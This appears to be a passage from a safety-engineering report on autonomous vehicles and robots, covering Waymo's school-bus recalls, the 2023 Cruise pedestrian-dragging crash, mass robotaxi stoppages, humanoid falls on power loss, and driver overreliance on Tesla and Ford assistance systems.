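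Cars kept passing school buses after the fix, but the finding doesn't establish whether a remaining conflict between the rules was the cause. Koopman wrote that Waymo seemed to have two failed fixes for the problem. If the conflict remained, the fix was faulty. But the fix may have removed the conflict completely, in which case the recall was too narrow because it addressed only one of the reasons cars passed school buses. The danger to children is the same in both cases, but engineers would have to look for the fault in different places.

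Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and favoured further talks on how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires someone to record the violation. Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to enforcement cameras on the district's buses, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

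Waymo's cars have also moved off too early in other situations. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. These failures resemble the school bus incidents but may not have the same cause.

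### How many pairs there are to check

An engineer could have found the original conflict by checking whether the two rules could ever require opposite actions. Checking every pair of functions is difficult because n functions form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Functions | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

At five minutes a pair, checking every pair among 200 functions would take one analyst about 1,660 hours, most of a working year. Whether two rules conflict can also depend on the situation. The two rules in the school bus case do not conflict on an empty street or behind a moving bus. Checking each pair in ten situations would mean 199,000 cases. The school bus problem arguably belongs in the last column of the table, since it involved two rules and a predictor.

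Most pairs need no attention, though. The function that sets the cabin temperature is unlikely to conflict with the one that stops for red lights. An analyst can start with functions that can issue opposing commands. If 12 of the 200 functions can make a stopped car move and 15 can hold it still, that leaves 12 × 15 = 180 pairs to examine. One pair would be "get out of a priority vehicle's way" and "stay stopped for a school bus". This shortcut makes the search manageable, but it misses other kinds of conflict, such as the radar interference that led Uber to switch off Volvo's emergency braking.

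It also requires functions that an analyst can list, which an end-to-end network may not have. Koopman would expect such a network to struggle with fairly rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign mounted on a bus. He does not claim that this caused Waymo's incidents.

### Tracing the effects of an update

Even if analysts examine all 180 pairs before the first release, a later update can make a harmless pair dangerous. Engineers use change impact analysis to decide what to examine again. They list the part they intend to change, the parts that use its output, the parts that use the output of those, and so on until the list stops growing. For each part on the list, they look up the hazards and tests that depend on it. They then do regression testing, rerunning tests that the earlier version passed to check that the new version still passes them.

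Listing the parts of the system that a change could affect can save a great deal of work when the change is well contained. If engineers change how the passenger screen rounds the remaining distance, the list probably ends at the screen. The list for a change to the predictor is much longer, because most driving decisions depend on what other road users are about to do. It would include the rule about priority vehicles along with nearly everything else that controls the car, so it would give engineers no particular reason to check school buses.

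A predictor that has learned from data is harder still to analyse. Waymo's report does not specify whether its predictor was a neural network, but such predictors usually are. Retraining a network can change a very large number of its internal values at once. Engineers cannot compare the old and new versions line by line and see which situations will turn out differently, as they often can with conventional code. They have to rely on tests, and an average score can hide a change in a rare situation. Suppose they try both versions on 100,000 recorded scenes, of which 100 contain a stopped school bus:

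| | Old predictor | New predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 100,000 scenes | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors in the 100 school bus scenes | 5 | 60 |

These invented figures show how a predictor can make a third fewer errors overall but twelve times as many around school buses. Engineers who looked only at the top row would release it.

Regression tests of the separate parts might not reveal the problem either. The rule about priority vehicles has not changed, so if engineers test it with stored predictions from the old version, it will give the old results. They have to run the new predictor and the rule together. The test must also continue after the car stops. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for the buses before driving on, so a test that ends when the car stops would record a pass and miss the car driving on a few seconds later.

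A more promising check is to run the complete old and new software on the same recordings and list every scene where their decisions differ. Engineers could then look first at scenes where the old version stays stopped and the new one starts moving. Recorded traffic cannot react to the new version, but here the decision to move is enough to reveal the problem. The recordings must include plenty of stopped school buses, which takes some planning because cars collecting data in June and July will encounter very few.

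Waymo's recall report does not describe how the company tested the August release, so it may have made some of these checks.

### The entry STPA could have produced

STPA offers a way to reach the hazard without comparing functions in pairs. For the command to move off, one entry could read:

*The automated driving system gives the command to move off while a stopped school bus still has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.*

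This entry is easy to write because it nearly restates the traffic law. Waymo's engineers must have known that a car has to wait for a school bus, because they had designed the cars to stop for one. In the broad sense, then, the hazard was listed, and the case looks more like a failed safeguard. The engineers may have overlooked how the safeguard could fail. Analysts look for such causes in STPA's fourth step, and if they know about the rule for priority vehicles, they could plausibly list "the software determines that the car is blocking the bus." It is much less obvious that a future change to the predictor would make this cause common.

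Naming the unsafe command in a worksheet before the first release would therefore not have affected the August update unless somebody reopened the worksheet when the predictor changed. The entry is more useful if engineers turn it into a test, "the car stays stopped until the signals end", and run it on the complete software before every release. They do not have to foresee the cause, because the test checks only what the car does. The test could still miss the problem if its simulated buses differed from the ones that confused the predictor, so engineers would need to vary the street, the traffic and the car's direction of approach.

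Engineers can also build the entry into the software as a limit that other rules cannot override. Waymo's November fix was similar: getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. With such a limit, engineers have to decide what the car should do if an ambulance comes up behind it while it waits for a bus, or if a police officer waves it through. Every exception they allow is another rule that could conflict with the limit.

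The limit also works only while the software registers that the signals are on. On 12 January the agent's answer removed the reason to wait. Analysts would need an entry for a different controller to cover that event, such as "the remote agent replies that a school bus has no active signals while its stop arm is out." STPA would not have prompted them to write that entry if they had left remote agents out of the control structure.

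## Stopping and pulling over as sources of harm

In the school bus incidents, Waymo's cars would have been safe if they had stayed where they were. Engineers apply the same idea widely, designing machines to stop, pull over or cut their own power when they cannot continue normally. These fallback actions prevent accidents, but they can also injure people, and analysts may overlook this risk if they assume the danger ends once the machine has taken the action.

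### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is a condition in which a machine poses an acceptably low risk, so that it can stay there until somebody deals with the problem. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, engineers normally choose locked joints and no power. The equivalent for a driverless car is a "minimal risk condition", such as being parked at the roadside with hazard lights flashing. Cruise (2024) sorted faults into five levels according to how well the car could still drive:

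| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Degraded driving performance | Pull over at a safe place and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions | Slow gradually to a stop, away from high-risk places such as junctions |
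| 5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Stop quickly in the lane |

The worse the fault, the fewer places the car can stop. At level 5, it could end up stationary in the middle lane of a fast road.

An ordinary hazard worksheet can miss the harm a stopped car causes. In an FMEA table, an analyst might list the effect of a failed computer as "car stops in lane" and rate the severity as low because the car is no longer moving. The table then has no line for what can happen to a stationary car. A fault tree for "car hits a person" has no branch for a fire engine that arrives late because a robotaxi blocked the street. Koopman and Widen note that the industry's usual safety terms do not primarily cover this kind of loss.

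Analysts also need to count unnecessary stops. Suppose a fleet's cars stop in their lanes 1,000 times a year because the software is uncertain, and ten of those stops prevent a crash. If one stop in 200 causes another vehicle to run into the car, the stops prevent ten crashes and cause five. Engineers might then make the software more cautious, so that the cars stop 2,000 times a year but still avoid only ten crashes. The stops would then cause ten crashes as well, so there would be no net reduction.

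Analysts can find such hazards with STPA if they examine "stop" and "pull over" like any other command. Stopping is unsafe on a railway crossing or outside a fire station. Pulling over is unsafe where the roadside is flooded, as in the Atlanta car park, or when someone is under the car.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. Both moved off when the light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a pedestrian crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit the pedestrian without braking and threw them into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

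Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's video and sensor data:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | The pedestrian separates from the Nissan |
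| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits the pedestrian at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The anti-lock brakes activate as the left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's movement |
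| 5.8 | The software registers a fault and commands an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car reaches its final position |

Before the first impact, the Cruise software correctly tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its plan for the car's own route did not account for the possible consequences of that collision. Exponent counted this as a contributing factor, though it also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. To avoid the impact by braking, the car would have had to start braking the moment the pedestrian landed in the lane. Braking slightly later could still have made the impact less severe.

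According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise's software also detected a collision, but it got the point of impact wrong. It inferred that point from the objects it had been tracking just beforehand, and the pedestrian was mostly hidden from the lidars that supplied this information. They could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and chose to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

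The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response did not require it to move. But its map mislabeled the edge of the lane, and the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the pedestrian. Correcting either the side-impact classification or the map label would apparently have kept the car where it was.

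The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. It finally stopped the car because the left rear wheel had turned a different amount from the others, which looked like a vehicle fault. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

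Cruise's engineers had evidently recognised that driving on after a serious collision was dangerous, because they had provided an emergency stop for that case, so the crash seems to have involved a failed safeguard. The safeguard relied on tracking data at a moment when such data are likely to be poor, since a car's sensors have difficulty detecting somebody right against the bumper or under the car. Moving after hitting a pedestrian may kill, which is far worse than blocking a lane for a while after a minor side impact. A safer default would be to keep the car still after any impact with a person until someone has established where that person is. Koopman and Widen make much the same criticism.

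More driving would probably not have exposed the flaw sooner. The crash was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian. Code that runs only after a collision gets almost no use on the road, so engineers have to test it deliberately, for example with dummies placed where the lidars cannot detect them.

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems on 7 November 2023. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), the company had already updated its supervised test cars and would repair the driverless ones before returning them to service. In a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise described the defect as pulling over when the car should have remained stationary. This implies that the updated cars would still pull over after some collisions, so the software would still have to determine which collisions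 called for it.

Cruise also failed to explain the dragging to regulators. On the night of the crash, its communications staff, who did not yet know about the pull-over, drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew what had happened, including some who were about to brief officials. Those giving the briefings tried to show the complete video, but internet problems probably disrupted it in three of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

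Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

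### The San Francisco power cut

Stopping may be reasonable for one car but can cause serious trouble when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and left major junctions without working traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

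Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes part of the congestion to a backlog of requests for remote assistance. The company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that the answers were delayed. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. During this one, the company paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

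Waymo also reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that the basic rule worked, but the company did not say how many crossings stalled. If the success rate was 98 per cent, there would have been about 143 failures alongside 7,000 successes. The failures matter more than their number suggests, because a successful crossing takes seconds and a car waiting for an answer from remote staff can block a junction for minutes. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others in images from that Saturday. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately.

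As a remedy, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively". This should reduce requests for a human check, but it may also remove that check in some cases where it was useful, such as when a signal is still working but is hard for the cameras to make out.

A robotaxi company could have foreseen the problem. In 2024 Koopman and Widen described a group of robotaxis stranded when a concert on another street overloaded the mobile phone network. They asked what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or power to traffic signals. Waymo had prepared for individual dark signals, but apparently not for the number of requests a large power cut would generate. After the December failure, Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake (*Waymo's San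 Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

### How many agents a fleet needs

Suppose 2 per cent of 1,000 cars need help at the same moment, and each request takes an agent two minutes. Five agents would clear the backlog of 20 requests in eight minutes. They would release five cars every two minutes, so the average car would be stuck for five minutes.

That calculation assumes that no new requests arrive. In a long power cut, cars keep reaching dark signals. Suppose each moving car reaches one every five minutes, or 12 an hour. The number of agents needed to keep up then depends on how often the software asks for help:

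| Share of dark signals that lead to a request | Requests per hour from 1,000 cars | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 4 |
| 2% | 240 | 8 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 40 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 200 |

Five agents can answer 150 requests an hour, so they would keep up at 1 per cent but not at 2 per cent. At 2 per cent the queue would grow until 375 cars were stuck and the 625 still moving sent only 150 requests an hour. The real outcome could be worse, because stuck cars hold up other traffic, or better, if the company takes cars off the road early.

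A company can hire more agents, but most would have little to do on a normal day. It can also reduce the number of requests, or have cars wait short of a junction so they do not block it. Koopman argues that companies need to plan for surges and warns that an agent may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. Agents may also lack the authority to move a car remotely. Rushing agents would shorten the queue but risk more wrong answers, like the one about the school bus in Austin.

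### Why cars with the same software fail together

A company planning for an average day might expect about 20 of its 1,000 cars to need help in any given hour. How far the number strays from 20 depends on whether the cars' problems are independent. If each car has a probability p of needing help, and ρ is the correlation between any two of the n cars, the variance of the total is:

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

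The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average. When p is 2 per cent and there is no correlation, it is about 4.4 cars, so an hour with 40 requests would be extremely unlikely. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 15 cars, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 44. The average is 20 in all three cases, so a company that looked only at its average would not notice the difference.

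Cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, maps, phone networks and remote assistance centres, so a flaw in any of these can make them all fail together. For example, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. Koopman told Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that fleets lose the variety of human drivers because computer drivers "all react the same way".

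Cars running the same software do not always behave identically. During the San Francisco power cut, some Waymo cars crossed dark signals while others, presumably with the same software, stood still, probably because traffic and visibility differed between junctions. But the formula shows that even a modest correlation between cars is enough to overwhelm a remote assistance team sized for the average number of requests.

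### Wuhan and other mass stoppages in 2026

The largest well-reported stoppage of 2026 began on 31 March in Wuhan, China. At 8:57 p.m. police started receiving reports that driverless taxis from Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, and police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)). Police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but GDN Online reported that some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic.

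The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reported that some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads without pulling over or activating an emergency protocol. But videos showed stationary cars with their hazard lights flashing, which is close to what Cruise prescribed for a car that had lost its main driving functions. The Apollo Go cars may therefore have carried out a fallback action as designed.

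The cause is uncertain. After about 30 minutes, one car gave an automated message attributing the problem to a "network issue", according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communications breakdown was more likely. If so, engineers had designed the cars to respond to a lost connection by stopping, which was safe only if each car was somewhere safe to stop, and more than 100 cars lost the connection at the same time. China then suspended new licences for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision under set conditions, and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews (Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026)).

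A car that has stopped safely may not be able to stay where it is. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that the cars blocked traffic. An analysis that treats waiting as safe should therefore account for how long the battery will last.

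Tests of one car at a time will not reveal these problems. Koopman proposed to Yoshida that San Francisco hold a full disaster rehearsal with robotaxis on the streets. Koopman argues that only a trial run can expose wrong assumptions, such as an outdated hospital telephone number. American airports already have to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years. A rehearsal would be expensive and disruptive, but a company could start more cheaply by sending its remote assistance centre several hundred simulated requests within a few minutes.

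### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Cutting the power to a robot that balances on two legs can create a new hazard because the robot, unlike a car, may fall over. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), Prather, Keller and other members of a study group at the engineering association IEEE put the average humanoid robot at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. They warn that engineers must generally assume such a robot is unstable, even with every joint locked. If it falls, it could trap a child or an elderly person underneath.

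The fall can be quick. As a rough model, treat the robot as a rigid body whose weight is concentrated 0.9 metres above its ankles. While the lean is small, it grows as:

lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t / √(h / g))

Here h is the height of the weight, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. A lean of 1 degree becomes about 10 degrees after 0.9 seconds and 26 degrees after 1.2 seconds, so someone standing nearby would have very little time to move away.

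The fall also means that people need to be farther away. The warehouse robot described earlier has to stay farther from a person than its braking distance. A humanoid that needs half a metre to stop and then falls forward could hit someone about 2.1 metres from where it began to stop, because its height adds another 1.6 metres.

Workers often press an emergency stop because somebody is already too close, which is when a humanoid's fall would be most dangerous. A conventional emergency stop cuts the power either at once or after a controlled halt. A controlled halt could give a humanoid time to crouch or sit down, but it needs enough space and a working balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. Prather and Keller note that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards. A walking robot may have to take another step or swing an arm to avoid falling, and either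 movement could hit someone.

Engineers also lack a good way to measure whether a robot can stop safely. Existing standards rate a safety function by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which works well for random hardware faults, but balance also depends on what the robot is doing and on the surface beneath it. A robot might recover from 99 per cent of stumbles on dry concrete but only 60 per cent on a wet ramp, with every component working in both cases. Prather and Keller therefore recommend measuring how often the robot succeeds under specified conditions, and compare the problem to the one ISO 21448 addresses for cars. No standard tests for this existed when they wrote.

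The draft standard ISO/CD 25785-1, from the International Organization for Standardization, is meant to fill part of the gap. Existing standards either exclude balancing robots in industry or do not deal with the risks of their movement, according to BSI, Britain's standards body. The draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition therefore takes account of loss of power. The draft is intended to cover all significant hazards in normal use and in misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and a second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into a workplace. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the requirements could still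 change.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which leaves out homes. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to do jobs such as helping an elderly person out of bed. If such a robot develops a fault halfway through the lift, cutting the power could drop the person, and freezing could leave the person hanging in its arms. An existing standard for assisted-living robots, IEC 63310, recommends that some of them be able to finish their intended task. In the middle of a lift, the robot may have to keep moving until the person is back on the bed to reach the nearest safe state.

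## Wrong assumptions about drivers, workers and operators

Engineers often rely on a person for safety when a machine cannot operate safely on its own. A driver is supposed to watch the road while the car steers, and a factory worker is supposed to stay outside the robot's fence. Analysts count these roles as safeguards, which lowers the risk they calculate. If people don't behave as the analysts assumed once the machine is deployed, the real risk is higher than calculated. Everyday use of the machine can also change how people behave.

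### How an analysis credits a person

ISO 26262 bases an event's risk level on three ratings, one of which depends on an assumption about how well people can avoid the harm. In the standard's guidance, an event is simply controllable if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, and normally controllable if at least 90 per cent could. A potentially fatal event in a common driving situation has risk level B if it is simply controllable, but level D, the highest, if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm.

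The number of crashes depends on how often the machine makes a dangerous error and how often the person fails to correct it:

crashes = errors × (1 − share of errors the person catches)

With invented figures for a car that needs supervision, the effect looks like this:

| | Errors per 100 million miles | Share the driver catches | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the analysts assumed | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
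| In service | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| In service, with software that errs a tenth as often | 100 | 80% | 20 |

A driver who catches 80 per cent of errors, which sounds fairly dependable, misses 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 100, so there are 20 times as many crashes. In the last row, the software makes a tenth as many errors, but there are still twice as many crashes as the analysts expected.

Engineers could test the 99 per cent figure before release. By the rule of three, if drivers caught 300 errors in a row, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share they miss would be 1 per cent. But the result would apply only to drivers like those in the test. People who tried a car for the first time while researchers watched are likely to be more alert than owners who have commuted in it for a year.

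### The Autopilot crashes

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes it as a Level 2 system, which means that the driver must supervise it constantly. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the regulator describes its review of 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. It placed 467 of them in three groups:

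| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver accidentally switched off the steering function, and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. Of the remaining 489 crashes, another vehicle was at fault in 165, and investigators had too little information about 131. The regulator separately counted another 75 that involved a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system.

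Drivers in the first group often had plenty of time to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to measure it, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact. A car at 70 miles per hour travels more than 150 metres in that time. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes where investigators could establish how the driver responded, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

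These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged, so a driver could satisfy the monitoring without watching the road. Tesla had built the system to prevent inattention, so it evidently knew that drivers might stop paying attention. The case therefore looks more like a failed safeguard than a hazard Tesla had not identified.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an outlier. When a Tesla driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. The other systems tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the system too much.

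When the automatic steering switched off, the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed, so a driver could easily fail to notice that it was no longer following the lane. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

NHTSA concluded that weak driver monitoring combined with a permissive system had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". There is strong evidence that many of the drivers in these crashes were not paying attention, but it doesn't show what share of Autopilot's errors drivers catch, because crash files don't include drivers who notice a parked fire engine and brake in time. The crash rate was also uncertain because Tesla did not learn of every crash.

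### The recall and the query that followed

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles, covering every model with Autopilot. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, in which case overriding the steering would also turn off the cruise control
- the car demanded more attention near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways
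- it monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot started
- drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week
- on two models, the warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query into whether the changes had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) refers to 20 crashes, including all three types, in cars that already had the update. The regulator's test centre had covered the cabin camera and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change the setting while driving. Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to get away with the smallest remedy possible.

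The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed. The three groups had 216 crashes in roughly the last year of NHTSA's review, or about 18 a month, compared with fewer than five a month in the four and a half months after the recall. This apparent fall does not show that the remedy worked either, because the count was preliminary and not every car received the update at once. The camera test is better evidence of a weakness because it compared the warnings directly, though only with the camera covered.

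By the end of 2025, 98.8 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers were watching the road.

### Supervising a more capable system

FSD can also respond to traffic signals and change lanes, so its drivers must supervise more kinds of decisions. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by cars using it. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction against a red light. At least some of the cars in red-light incidents had first come to a complete stop.

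A driver whose car has stopped correctly at a red light has little reason to expect it to move off. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it will travel 4 metres in two seconds and 9 metres in three. That may put it in the path of crossing traffic before even an attentive driver can react. NHTSA is therefore examining whether unexpected manoeuvres leave drivers enough time to supervise. If drivers have too little time, better monitoring of their eyes will not solve the problem.

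Drivers also depend on the car to warn them when poor visibility impairs its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation.

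If drivers have learned to look up only when the car alerts them, they will miss nearly every hazard for which there is no alert. If the alert fails one time in ten, the alert and the driver will then fail together close to one time in ten. An analyst who assumes that the two fail independently, each one time in ten, might estimate that they fail together only one time in 100.

By September 2026, NBC News had identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from that year. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether the regulator had tested Tesla's safeguards against drivers who use hats or sunglasses to interfere with the camera. The videos suggest that driver monitoring can fail completely, but 43 videos from a fleet of millions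 can't establish how often it does. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that European authorities had meanwhile approved FSD based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further US cases. A report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash. In an earlier case in Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. This is a different failure from inattention, and a stricter attention check might not have prevented it.

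Ford has had the same problem as Tesla. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a Ford using the company's hands-free BlueCruise system hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. The NTSB found that drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to both. It also found that Ford's driver monitoring did not effectively counter distraction, Collision Repair Mag reported. Ford replied that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Both findings can be true, since a monitoring system may work as designed and still fail to keep a driver's attention.

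### Why reliable machines get less attention

Improving a system can make it harder to supervise. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year in a car that makes a noticeable error every 100 miles gets 120 reminders a year to stay alert. If the car improves to one error every 10,000 miles, the driver gets about one. The driver will also have traveled thousands of miles during which watching the road seemed to make no difference.

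Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the result "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Good experiences increase reliance, while serious failures are too rare to correct it. The paper is about AI systems in general, and its graph of the process is an illustration rather than a measurement. But the idea fits the Autopilot crashes well and would explain why a short trial before release can give a misleadingly good result.

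A company's statements to its customers may add to the gap. In a June letter to the regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that Tesla's claims about FSD's safety could influence how drivers use it. A driver who believes the car is much safer than a human has a plausible reason to stop watching.

People may also use the machine in situations the analysts did not include. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, speeding and probably using a phone. Some people who would not normally drive when drunk or exhausted may do so if they expect the car to do most of the driving. An analysis based on typical drivers would then overestimate how often the person behind the wheel can take over. Paying people to watch the car does not solve the problem either, as Uber's operator in Tempe showed.

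### Workers inside the fence

Factory robots have a simpler safeguard, a fence that keeps people away from the arm and a gate that stops the robot when opened. This works well for people passing by, but workers have to go inside to repair the robot, clear a jam or set up a new task.

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), counted 41 robot-related deaths. Stationary robots accounted for 83 per cent of them. In 78 per cent, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these workers were doing maintenance on the robot at the time. The technical manual of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents occurred during programming, set-up, testing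 or repair rather than normal operation.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs.

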